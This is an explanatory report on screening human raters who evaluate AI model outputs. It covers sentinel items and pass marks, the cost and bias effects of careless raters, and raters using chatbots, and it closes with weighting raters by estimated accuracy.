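| 2 of 2 | 90% | 25% | 6.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 99% | 31% | 7.3% |
| 4 of 4 | 81% | 6% | 1.9% |
| 8 of 10 | 99% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 9 of 10 | 91% | 1% | 0.3% |

Requiring raters to answer four out of four sentinel items correctly leaves a similar share of careless raters as requiring eight out of ten. But if 80 of 100 raters are careful, the four-item test removes about 15 of those 80, while the ten-item test removes about one.

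The longer test can also be cheaper. Suppose the researcher pays everyone, including those who fail. If each person rates 40 ordinary items, the researcher pays for 1.66 answers for each ordinary rating kept when there are four sentinels, and 1.56 when there are ten. If each person rates only ten ordinary items, the shorter test is cheaper, at 2.11 paid answers against 2.49. The two tests cost the same at about 25 ordinary items per person.

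Guessers are less likely to pass when each sentinel has more answer options. With four options per sentinel and a pass mark of three correct out of four sentinels, 99% of careful raters and 5% of guessers pass. These rates are about the same as with a pass mark of eight out of ten on yes/no sentinels.

A percentage pass mark can be stricter than it looks when there are few sentinels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which had people label German TikTok comments for hate speech, required at least 80% accuracy on instructed sentinels. One candidate who got two out of three right was excluded. With three sentinels, an 80% pass mark allows no mistakes, so it would exclude 14% of raters who are right 95% of the time.

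*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had people judge posts about well-being in bundles of 30, each with three instructed sentinels, and excluded the ratings of anyone who failed more than one sentinel. Under this rule, 99% of careful raters would pass. Half of guessers would also pass if each sentinel had two answer options, but only about 10% would if each had five.

A fixed limit on failed checks is unfair when some raters do much more work than others. Raters in *ConVAWG* could be excluded for failing more than two checks. Someone who fails 5% of checks has a 1% chance of failing more than two out of 10, but a 32% chance of failing more than two out of 40. A minimum pass rate, applied only after a rater has seen enough checks, is fairer unless the checks are so easy that careful raters almost never fail them.

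### What careless raters do to the results

A careless rater's answers don't depend on what the model wrote, so they pull every model's mean rating toward the same value. If careful raters would give a model an average of m, careless raters give every model an average of r, and a share c of the ratings comes from careless raters, then

expected mean = (1 − c) × m + c × r

When two models are compared, the part due to careless raters is the same for both and cancels out. What remains is

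expected difference = (1 − c) × (difference among careful raters)

Suppose careful raters would call 70% of model X's responses helpful and 60% of model Y's, but 20% of the ratings come from careless raters who call half of each model's responses helpful. The expected results are then 66% for X and 58% for Y, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.

Collecting more ratings from the same pool would make the estimate more precise, but the expected difference would still be 8 points. Detecting it as reliably as a 10-point difference would take roughly 1 / 0.8² = 1.56 times as many ratings. That would cost about as much as the screening in the example above, with ten sentinels and 40 ordinary items per person. After screening, when 1.4% of raters are careless, the expected difference is 9.9 points.

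The formula assumes that careless raters judge both models equally often. If they don't, one of two equally good models can look better, as can also happen with an uneven mix of strict and lenient raters. Assigning items to raters at random prevents systematic imbalances of this kind.

The effect on reference labels can be larger. If careful raters are right 90% of the time and one rating in five is a guess, a single rating is right 82% of the time. A majority vote of five independent ratings then mislabels about 44 items in 1,000, compared with 9 when everyone is careful.

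### Should raters see the right answers?

Hidden sentinels show how people work when they don't know which items are checks. With visible sentinels, raters see the right answer after they respond, so these items also train them, much like the four practice examples that DeepMind gave GopherCite's raters.

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested visible sentinels for Amazon in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew a box around every face in photos of 1 to 14 people. The researchers scored how closely the boxes overlapped with the reference boxes, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and a missed face counts as zero.

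| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard pay, no sentinels | 73.7 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low base pay plus a bonus for each correct box | 59.5 |
| Photos divided into smaller tasks (two versions) | 67.5 and 71.7 |
| Workers added to one another's boxes | 55.6 |
| Visible sentinels at regular intervals | 75.5 |

Only visible sentinels improved on the standard method. An improved version scored 79.3. It showed workers their current accuracy, gave them another sentinel whenever they failed one, paid bonuses for good work, and blocked people who failed three in a row and had a low overall average. Because this version combined several changes, it isn't clear which helped most.

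The study didn't test hidden sentinels, so it doesn't show that visible ones are better. The gain of 1.8 points from the basic version is also uncertain. The statistical test compared individual submissions, but only 24 people produced the baseline submissions, so a few unusual workers could have caused much of the difference. Many workers left after seeing several visible sentinels. Hettiachchi and colleagues welcome this as a sign that quality checks discouraged some people, but the workers who stayed may have been better from the start.

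Feedback makes sense when an item has a right answer, as a face box does. It is riskier when the study asks for opinions. If a rater prefers the shorter of two responses and learns that the "correct" choice was the longer one, they may start choosing longer responses throughout the job. Their ratings would agree more with other people's but reflect their own preferences less. Hidden sentinels with obvious answers are safer for such questions.

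### How many sentinels, and where?

Hettiachchi and colleagues also compared three ways to place visible sentinels. One group of workers got them all at the beginning. Another got one for every four ordinary tasks, with the starting point shifted so that workers couldn't predict them. A third group got them at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on up to 50, and after that in one task out of 20.

All three groups had similar average scores, between 75.4 and 75.7. But quality fell as workers did more tasks when all the sentinels came at the beginning, and stayed steady in the other two groups. Over 100 tasks, the third pattern needed 11 sentinels, compared with 20 for regular placement. It is a sensible default for long jobs because it catches problems early and still checks for fatigue later. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* also used fewer sentinels over time, from about ten per 100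 items in the qualification test to five in the pilot and three in the main job.

For tasks such as estimating prices, Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of sentinels should be about the square root of the number of answers a rater gives. A rater who gives 100 answers would see ten sentinels. The rule was not designed for yes/no screening, but ten sentinels are also enough to apply the eight-out-of-ten pass mark above.

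The correct answers to the sentinels should be balanced too. If nearly all of them are "yes", someone who always says yes will pass. When visible sentinels are used for training, an unbalanced set may also teach raters that one answer is usually right. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study of people judging search results for relevance, in which training worked best when the sentinels covered all the possible answers equally often.

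### Making sentinels and correcting them

Writing sentinels by hand takes time, and a small set becomes less effective as raters recognize the items or share them. In 2011, CrowdFlower, a crowd platform that later became part of Appen, published Programmatic Gold, a method for generating sentinels automatically. Software takes items with known answers and adds specific kinds of errors that raters tend to miss. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, this allows a higher proportion of sentinels without increasing costs.

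The same idea works for model outputs. A researcher can take a summary known to be accurate, change a date or remove the word "not", and check whether raters notice. A person should look at a sample of the altered items, because some changes won't create an error.

Generating errors is harder when raters choose which response they prefer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that good sentinels should look like the ordinary items and have certain answers, because a wrong answer to a close call doesn't reveal carelessness.

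They find such items with a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and pick the pairs for which its prediction is most confident. Across six datasets, the most confident 10% of the model's predictions matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in most cases. They recommend preparing at least a few tens of sentinels, so that raters can't easily learn to recognize them, and suggest that experts check the selection. That check is important because a reward model can be confidently wrong, and at a match rate of 90%, one sentinel in ten would have a disputed answer.

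They then compared these sentinels with instructed ones. Ninety people on Prolific each chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were sentinels. For half of the people, those two pairs looked like all the others. For the rest, the same two pairs included an instruction to select a particular response. The researchers measured accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs, which also had fairly clear answers:

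| Sentinels | Accuracy of people who passed both | Accuracy of people who failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Included an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of sentinel item identified people who did worse on the other items. The natural-looking ones separated them from everyone else by four more points, but that difference could easily be due to chance, because the experiment had only 45 people in each half and seven ordinary items per person.

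One of the instructed sentinels told people to select a response with tips for humiliating a former partner, although the task was to choose the safer response. A careful rater could have failed this check by following the main instructions. Instructed sentinels should never require an answer that contradicts the task.

Even well-chosen sentinels sometimes have the wrong answer in the key. One warning sign is that many raters fail the same sentinel but pass nearly all the others. If 30 of 50 otherwise reliable raters choose "harmless" for a sentinel marked "harmful", the researcher should recheck the item before removing anyone. If the answer is debatable, they should drop the sentinel, recalculate everyone's score, and keep the ratings of those who now pass.

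CrowdFlower let workers challenge the answer to a sentinel, which reveals such problems sooner. It also suggested in its documentation turning ordinary items into new sentinels when all of their raters had agreed. This takes little work, but someone should check the answers first, since raters can agree on a mistake.

### Do bonuses make raters more careful?

A researcher can pay a bonus to raters who pass the sentinels, as well as removing those who fail. Liu and colleagues offered everyone in their experiment a bonus worth half the basic fee for getting both sentinels right. The experiment compared two kinds of sentinel, and because everyone was offered the bonus, it doesn't show whether the bonus improved anyone's work.

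Hettiachchi and colleagues offered some workers a bonus for staying above a required accuracy on visible sentinels, and warned others that poor results would exclude them from future tasks. The groups' average scores, 74.7 and 75.5 respectively, were not statistically significantly different. A warning costs less than a bonus, but it puts more pressure on workers who can already lose income over an unexplained score.

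A bonus doesn't guarantee attention. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the researchers screened crowd workers in advance, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing a sentinel designed to be simple and visible. Only 24% of the workers passed. After spending almost £800, the researchers concluded that crowd workers weren't suitable for making partly subjective judgments of long texts.

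That conclusion may be too broad for a result from one task. When three quarters of raters fail, the researcher should also check whether the text is too long for the pay or the sentinel is less obvious than it seemed. Replacing everyone who failed would be expensive and might bring in more people with the same problem.

Liu and colleagues also analyze bonuses mathematically, using a model in which raters know the rules and choose how much effort to make. With only a few sentinels, a rater has to work well above the pass mark to be fairly sure of the bonus. With many, the result becomes more predictable, so the rater can save effort by aiming just above it. Adding sentinels therefore makes payment less dependent on luck, but much more slowly than it would if raters' effort never changed. In the model, the variance of the pass/fail result for a rater making the desired effort falls in proportion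 to

1 / √(n × log n)

where n is the number of sentinels. Going from 25 sentinels to 100 reduces the variance by a little more than half. Real raters are unlikely to calculate their effort this precisely, but the practical lesson is reasonable. A researcher who wants 95% accuracy shouldn't advertise a bonus for 80%.

### Setting the exclusion rules in advance

A researcher who chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, pick the one that makes a preferred model look best. Before the ratings arrive, the researcher should therefore write down the pass mark, the minimum number of sentinels, any limits on working time, and what will happen to the ratings of people who fail or leave early.

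*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* excluded one person for taking too long, under rules registered in advance. Those rules didn't cover "straightliners", people who give the same answer to every question, so the researchers repeated their main analyses without them to see whether the results changed. One main estimate went from 0.339 to 0.343 and another from 0.129 to 0.120, so the conclusions didn't depend on whether straightliners were included.

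*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) removed raters without using sentinels. Five people rated each item, and the researchers estimated each person's competence with MACE, the method from the RAG study. In each batch, they discarded all the ratings of the person with the lowest estimate, and repeated this until Krippendorff's alpha reached at least 0.6. The final average alpha was 0.68.

As in the RAG study, removing the lowest-scoring raters raises agreement even if those raters were right, so the final alpha is weak evidence of how well the original raters agreed. Checking raters on sentinels, which are separate items with known answers, avoids this circularity. A study that filters by agreement should at least report alpha both before and after filtering.

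Many studies don't report any filtering. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long texts written by AI models. Only 6% described filtering the data, such as with attention checks, and 22% described any procedure to ensure the quality of the ratings. Some researchers used experts, students or themselves as raters, and may have seen less need for sentinels. Others may have checked their raters without mentioning it, so readers can't tell which studies were carefully checked.

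A useful report gives the number of people who started, failed the sentinels and finished, and the number of ratings removed for each model. It also includes the sentinels and their answers, unless the researcher plans to reuse them. The main result should appear both with and without the excluded raters. If 60 people start and 12 fail, readers should be able to see whether the same model wins when those 12 are included. The difference between the models will probably be somewhat smaller, because careless ratings dilute it. If the other model wins, the researcher needs to find out why before publishing a ranking.

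## What do sentinel items miss, and whom do they wrongly exclude?

Sentinels have obvious answers, so passing them shows only that a rater can handle easy items. A rater can read every word of a medical answer and pass every sentinel, but still not know that the recommended dose is dangerous. A rater who asks a chatbot for the answers can also pass. Some raters who work carefully fail.

### Attentive raters without the skill

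*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 in which Mechanical Turk workers judged stories, puns and other open-ended text. The most common scale had five points, and the most common number of raters per text was three. Fourteen papers didn't report the number of raters, and 32 didn't report the qualifications required of workers.

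The researchers then tested this common design on 200 writing prompts. Each prompt came with a story by a Reddit user and another by GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, both cut to at most 150 words. Three workers scored each story for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Workers had to live in an English-speaking country and have at least 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 90%. A new group of workers rated the human stories on each of three days, and another group rated the GPT-2 stories. Three English teachers rated both sets, a week apart, without knowing that a model had written one of them.

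| Raters | Coherence (human / GPT-2) | Relevance (human / GPT-2) | Likability (human / GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37 to 3.73 / 3.42 |
| Workers who saw both kinds side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| Teachers | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt. The teachers marked them down heavily for it, but workers who saw only one kind of story did not. On the third day, these workers gave the human stories 3.46 for relevance, almost the same as GPT-2's 3.44. A researcher who collected ratings that day could have reported that GPT-2 kept to the prompt as well as people did.

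When workers saw the two stories side by side, the gaps in their ratings were about two thirds as large as the teachers', so they could see much of the difference but had lacked a standard of comparison. The teachers had one because the same three people rated both sets and read the human stories first. The study therefore probably exaggerates how much more skilled the teachers were. Some workers also spent too little time on a story to have read it, and sentinel items might have caught them.

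Still, three more teachers from the freelance platform Upwork gave similar results. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with workers and $187.50 with the first group of teachers, so expertise did not cost much more. An agreement statistic wouldn't have revealed the teachers' expertise, though, since alpha for the coherence of the human stories was 0.14 both among the teachers and among the workers on the first day.

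Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or a machine had written a story, news article or recipe. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time, about chance, when it was GPT-3. These results came from workers who had given usable reasons, because the researchers had rejected those whose explanations were copied, too vague or at odds with their answers. The remaining workers mentioned spelling, grammar and style nearly twice as often as content, although GPT-3 rarely made mistakes of form. Practice on three examples, with the answers explained, raised accuracy to only 55%.

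Relevant experience can make a bigger difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked freelancers to pick out AI-written articles. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, though their confidence averaged 4 out of 5. Five frequent users, without any training, flagged 93% of the same AI articles and 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles. The group was small, and spotting AI text isn't the same as judging its quality. But the four confident non-experts would probably have passed any ordinary attention check.

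### Is the difference skill or taste?

Crowds and experts also disagree about the writing of newer models. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had people compare pairs of short passages in the style of famous authors, one by a trained writer and one by a 2024 model. The readers were 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated people on Prolific. The published odds ratios imply that the trained readers judged the AI passage better written about 27% of the time, and the Prolific readers about 57%.

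When the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, both groups preferred its writing, by 58% and 70%.

These results don't show that the Prolific readers were wrong. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found two main types of reader of AI fiction. One type, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, and the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes and expressive style. The trained readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues may have shared a taste, because they had also written the human passages, though they never judged their own. A publisher needs ratings from the public to learn what the public enjoys and from trained readers to learn whether a passage meets literary standards, and screening either group with sentinel items doesn't make it a substitute for the other.

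Taste is a weaker explanation when the task has a right answer. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Local students with a background in English were right 80.8% of the time, although English was their second language. Native speakers on Prolific who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who hadn't. The paper suggests that Prolific's question about expertise didn't make clear that it was about linguistics. A short test of the skill itself, like the one DeepMind used to choose its "super raters", is a better filter than a profile question.

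Attention checks don't guarantee agreement. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which measures whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, used attention checks with 468 Prolific workers, who gave each of 900 responses an average of 5.2 ratings. Agreement (alpha) between one worker and the average of the others was only 0.32, compared with 0.58 between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average. When the researchers examined disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to side with o3 and suggested that the workers lacked knowledge or time.

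*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts with crowd workers on 200 conversations in which one person supported another. The experts agreed well on some questions, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice, and poorly on others. The crowd's agreement with the experts was only weakly related to the experts' agreement with one another (correlation 0.17, compared with 0.67 for a language model). If the crowd had struggled only with the vague questions, its correlation should have been higher. People wrote all the replies, so this is indirect evidence about ratings of AI responses.

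One solution is to ask raters only the questions they can answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated AI answers to patients' questions for accuracy, completeness and possible harm. Ten lay people rated the same answers for ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on them.

### Raters who let a chatbot answer

A sentinel tests only whether an answer is right, so it can't show whether a person or a language model produced it. Xu and Malkin (2026) point out in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that language models can answer typical attention checks, arguably better than people can. Workers can also learn to recognize sentinels that a client reuses.

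AI help can even make a rater look unusually good. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in three studies. About 9% submitted text that they apparently hadn't typed, which suggests AI or other outside help. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so they would tend to pass a check that requires a minimum score.

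When raters consult an AI model, their ratings no longer reflect only human judgment. If several raters consult the same model, they will share its errors, and a study of whether people like AI responses will partly measure how the model rates those responses.

The most direct evidence of how often this happens comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They asked Prolific workers who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to also share their records of completed studies, then looked for ChatGPT conversations held during a study. The 408 workers had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer, and its labels agreed fairly well with a human check of 100 submissions (kappa 0.76).

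ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 submissions, or 1%. Correcting any misjudged conversations could raise that to at most 1.76%, the share of submissions during which workers had sent ChatGPT any message. The share of assisted submissions didn't rise detectably over the three years.

21 workers, about 5% of the total, made 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions falls to 0.4%. The published figures imply that these 21 had help on only about 6% of their submissions, so banning them would also discard a lot of unassisted work.

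About 53% of the assisted submissions involved AI help with a choice, a rating or another closed-ended answer, but Prolific's optional detector for AI assistance checks only open-ended answers. Clients paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions visibly prohibited AI and the client had made a payment decision.

Other estimates are much higher, partly because they count different things:

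| Source | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Submissions with ChatGPT's help | 1% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Workers who had ever had ChatGPT's help | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, survey of 2,500 workers | Workers who reported ever using AI in a study | 11% to 14% |
| Asher and colleagues, keystrokes | Participants with text they apparently hadn't typed | 9% |
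| Xu and Malkin, keystrokes and pasted text | Survey respondents with suspected AI answers | Under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on Mechanical Turk |
| Earlier work that Xu and Malkin cite | Mechanical Turk workers who used AI to summarize a text | 33% to 46% |

The 1% and the 68% are figures for the same people, who made an average of about 1,750 submissions each. Someone who uses ChatGPT in one of every 1,000 submissions has an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750 submissions.

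Task and platform matter too. Summarizing a text is tedious and easy to hand to a chatbot, while picking the better of two short replies may be quicker than asking a chatbot to do it. Xu and Malkin gave the same survey to about 50 people on each platform, so their percentages are uncertain, but the difference between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is too large to be due to chance.

Methods based on text or keystrokes can wrongly flag other pasted text as AI output, and surveys depend on people's honesty. The chat histories avoid both problems, but they come from volunteers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, which may raise the estimate. They also leave out other chatbots, which 76.5% of the volunteers used more than once a month, and this lowers it. The true rate on Prolific could therefore be above or below 1%, and the rate for a particular job could be far from the average. The 1% figure is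 still the best starting point for an ordinary Prolific study, but not for a long writing task or another platform.

Prolific also has a check for surveys that a chatbot completes by itself. In a study led by Prolific staff, the check correctly identified all 125 chatbot surveys and all 124 human ones, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* A person who asks a chatbot for help with one question is a different problem. In the chat histories, 40% of the assisted submissions contained only a single exchange with ChatGPT.

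Companies that supply paid experts have the same problem. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 404 Media, September 22, 2026) describes several contractors who lost work on OpenAI projects for using AI. One admitted using AI and shared a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors interviewed had worked for Mercor, one of these companies. Mercor said that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

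The interviews show that dismissals happened, but not how often contractors use AI. Another contractor told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A rater who does this only occasionally could still reach the pass mark.

### Careful people who fail

Every pass mark removes some careful raters by chance. *Data Quality Solutions*, a textbook chapter by Moss, Litman and Robinson from the recruitment company CloudResearch, shows how to estimate how many. It describes a study in which participants answered five check questions, each with only one plausible answer, such as whether they had recently used certain hair products that don't exist. They also reported whether they owned a Tesla, had gone scuba diving in the past year or were vegetarian. About 7% of Americans should say yes to at least one of those three.

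On one of the study's platforms, with 461 participants, the published percentages imply these results:

| Check questions failed | People | Said yes to at least one of the three rare things |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 7% |
| One | 37 | 27% |
| Two or more | 84 | 77% |

People who failed two or more checks were clearly unreliable, but those who failed exactly one were a mixture. If some of these 37 people answer like the top row and the rest like the bottom row, about 26 were reliable. A rule that removed everyone after one mistake would have excluded those 26 along with the 11 unreliable ones. The group is small, so this is a rough estimate, but it supports allowing one mistake when a study compares averages. Moss and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for estimating how common something rare is, because a few false answers can make the estimate several times too high.

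Careful people also misread questions. In another study that the chapter describes, a participant who had passed every check said they had drunk or gargled soapy water to prevent COVID-19. They explained in writing that their mother had made them wash their mouth out for cursing, so they had apparently missed the words about COVID-19. The same person could have failed a sentinel item with a similar qualification at the end. Asking for a short explanation of a failed check would help to separate a misreading from a random click.

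For other sentinels, the answer marked correct is a disputed opinion. Suppose a study of offensive humor uses three jokes as sentinels and counts "harmless" as the correct answer for each. In one group of raters, 10% sincerely find any given joke harmful. In another group of the same size, 40% do. If the researcher removes everyone who marks at least two of the jokes as harmful, and each rater's answers are independent, about 3% of the first group and 35% of the second are excluded. The second group falls from 50% to 40% of the raters, so the study will understate how many people take offense.

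Rastogi and colleagues avoided this in DIVE, their dataset of ratings of AI-generated images, by using five completely harmless pictures as sentinels. One was a photo of an Irish dog for a prompt that asked for one.

Filters based on disagreement can remove minority views even without a bad answer key. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites research showing that majority voting can erase important differences between raters, and removing the raters who most often differ from the majority has a similar effect. Suppose 80 raters each flag 10% of responses as offensive and 20 others each flag 50%, for an average of 18%. If the researcher removes the 20, the average falls to 10%. This is an improvement if the 20 were flagging at random, but a serious error if they were sincere. The number of flags is the same in either case, but sentinels with undisputed answers can help to distinguish careless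 raters from sincere ones.

### Working time, patterns and consistency

Researchers often look for other signs of carelessness, each of which can mislead:

| Signal | Careful raters it can flag | Poor ratings it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Very short working time | Fast readers and people who know the task well | Someone who leaves the page open while doing something else |
| The same answer nearly every time | People who sincerely find most of the items harmless | Random clicking |
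| Different answers to a repeated item | People who hesitate over a close call | Someone who always gives the same answer |
| Comments that sound like AI | People who write in a formal style | Ratings without comments |

A platform's record of working time can be badly wrong. Karpinska and colleagues found a worker who, according to Mechanical Turk, had spent an average of 360 seconds per story. The worker had accepted several tasks at once, so the clock ran on all of them together. The time between submissions averaged 22 seconds, with a median of 13. The fastest teacher took about four times that median.

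Across the experiments, workers with a median time below 40 seconds supplied about 42% of the ratings. On one day, removing them raised the average coherence score of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. This suggests the filter removed a lot of careless work, but applying it to three ratings per story would leave many stories with only one or two.

Speed is a weaker sign of AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use, and 28 of the 44 mentioned unusually fast work as a sign. In the chat histories, however, submissions that took longer were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so a minimum time is unlikely to catch most assisted workers. This doesn't show that they are slower than others on the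 same task, because longer studies may give people more reasons to ask for help.

Writing style is no safer as grounds for punishment. The 44 researchers could name more than one sign of AI use, and they mentioned text that sounded like AI as often as fast work. Seventeen of them had rejected submissions. The internal rules that Cox obtained for reviewers of OpenAI contractors' work forbid AI detectors as unreliable and instruct reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue.

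Even experts are sometimes inconsistent. Karpinska and colleagues had two of their teachers rescore 60 stories on which they had disagreed strongly, and in about 20% of cases one of the teachers changed their own earlier score. The rate would be lower on typical stories, since these were unusually difficult, but a rule that removed anyone who changed a score could have excluded professional teachers. On a five-point scale, it makes more sense to look for repeated changes of two points or more, preferably on items with a clear answer.

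### Reviewing suspicious raters by hand

Rastogi and colleagues used such signals to decide whose work to examine, not to remove people automatically. They first excluded 20 raters who had left too many images or sentinels unanswered. Software then flagged anyone who met at least one of these conditions:

- They got none of the five sentinels right.
- They finished in less than 20 minutes, when the average was 37.
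- They wrote fewer than two comments.
- Their answers about the same image often contradicted one another.
- They chose "not harmful" more than 35 times, out of about 55 images.

The last condition catches people who click "not harmful" every time, which would earn a perfect score on these sentinels. But a tolerant rater could also reach 35 honestly, because all five policy-trained raters had found nothing unsafe in more than a third of the images in the main set.

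The researchers therefore read each flagged rater's answers before deciding whether to keep them. They checked whether a mistake on a sentinel was understandable, for example because the rater had chosen "unsure" or explained the answer in a comment. Thoughtful comments could persuade them to keep a rater's data. Giving reasons that made no sense for the image counted heavily against a rater, as did spending less than 10 to 15 seconds on most images with an occasional long pause.

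Reviewing each case takes time, but only flagged raters need review, and it protects people whom a single rule would exclude. However, reviewers may find answers more reasonable when they agree with them. Two people could review each case separately, without seeing how the decision would change the study's results.

Researchers can exclude someone's ratings and still pay them. Xu and Malkin paid all their participants, including those they suspected of using AI. Rastogi and colleagues left the low-quality raters out of their main results but kept those raters' answers in the published dataset, so other researchers can check whether the exclusions were fair.

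## Should every rater count equally?

Excluding a rater gives that person's ratings a weight of zero and everyone else's a weight of one. A researcher can instead keep every rater and give the more accurate ones more weight.

Suppose five raters with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% judge yes/no items, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right 85.0% of the time. Excluding the two weakest raters raises this to 90.2%, while keeping all five and weighting them optimally raises it to 91.2%. Exclusion therefore provides most of the benefit in this example, and the researcher can gain the extra point from weighting only by knowing how accurate each rater is.

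### The best weights for a yes/no vote

The best weights follow from probability theory if raters err independently, each rater is equally accurate on "yes" items and "no" items, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A rater with accuracy p says yes with probability p when the true answer is yes, and with probability 1 − p when it is no. Their "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of yes by p / (1 − p), and their "no" divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has the weight

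weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The researcher adds the weights of everyone who said yes, subtracts the weights of everyone who said no, and chooses yes if the total is above zero. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) calls this the log-odds rule and notes that no other voting rule is right more often. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) credits it to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in the early 1980s.

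Suppose one rater with 90% accuracy says yes, and three raters with 60% accuracy say no. The first rater's vote has a weight of log(9) = 2.20. The other three have weights of log(1.5) = 0.405 each, or 1.22 in total, so yes wins, and the probability that yes is correct is 73%. Outweighing the 90% rater would take six 60% raters who all say no. With these four raters, the weighted vote therefore always matches the best rater's answer and is right 90% of the time, while a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 75.6% of the time.

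A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. A rater who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no". That makes sense if the rater misread the answer buttons, but a researcher should investigate before using the ratings.

### How uncertain is a rater's accuracy?

Researchers have to estimate each rater's accuracy, p, often from a few sentinels. If a rater gets nine out of ten right, a 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 60% to 98%. The matching weights run from 0.4 to 4.0, so two raters with the same score could deserve weights that differ by a factor of ten.

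A perfect score of ten out of ten causes a worse problem, because an estimated accuracy of 100% gives a rater infinite weight and lets that person overrule everybody else. About one in nine raters with a true accuracy of 80% would get such a score by luck. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) recommends a weight that rises linearly with accuracy. For yes/no items, this weight is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the rater's accuracy, so a rater with a perfect score counts five times as much as one with 60%.

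Another solution is to pull each estimate toward the group's average:

estimated accuracy = (number right + m × group average) / (number of sentinels + m)

Here m is the weight given to the group average, measured in sentinels. If the average is 80% and m is 10, a rater who gets ten out of ten sentinels right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, and one who gets five right has an estimated accuracy of 65%. m should be larger when raters' true accuracies are more alike. A value of 10 is about right if those accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. As a rater answers more sentinels, their own results get more weight relative to the group average.

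Because sentinels are easy, a researcher who sets weights also needs some items with trusted answers that are about as hard as the rest.

Uncertainty about raters' accuracy also matters when deciding whom to exclude. *Genie* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that has Mechanical Turk workers rate translations, summaries and other text written by AI models. The workers rate different outputs, so the researchers couldn't compare the workers with one another and instead used test items called sentinels. In 5% of the items, they replaced the model's output with a good reference answer, and in another 5% with the reference answer to a different item.

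Their preferred method assumes workers come from two groups, one careful and one careless. It estimates how accurate each group tends to be from everyone's sentinel results, then calculates the probability that a particular worker is careless. The researchers tested several versions on simulated workers, flagging anyone with at least a 99% probability of being careless. One version started by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely. Among workers who had seen one to four sentinels, only 56% of those it flagged were careless. A version that used everyone's results to estimate accuracy flagged no careful workers at that stage, but caught only 14% of the careless ones. With 15 or more sentinels, both versions were almost always right.

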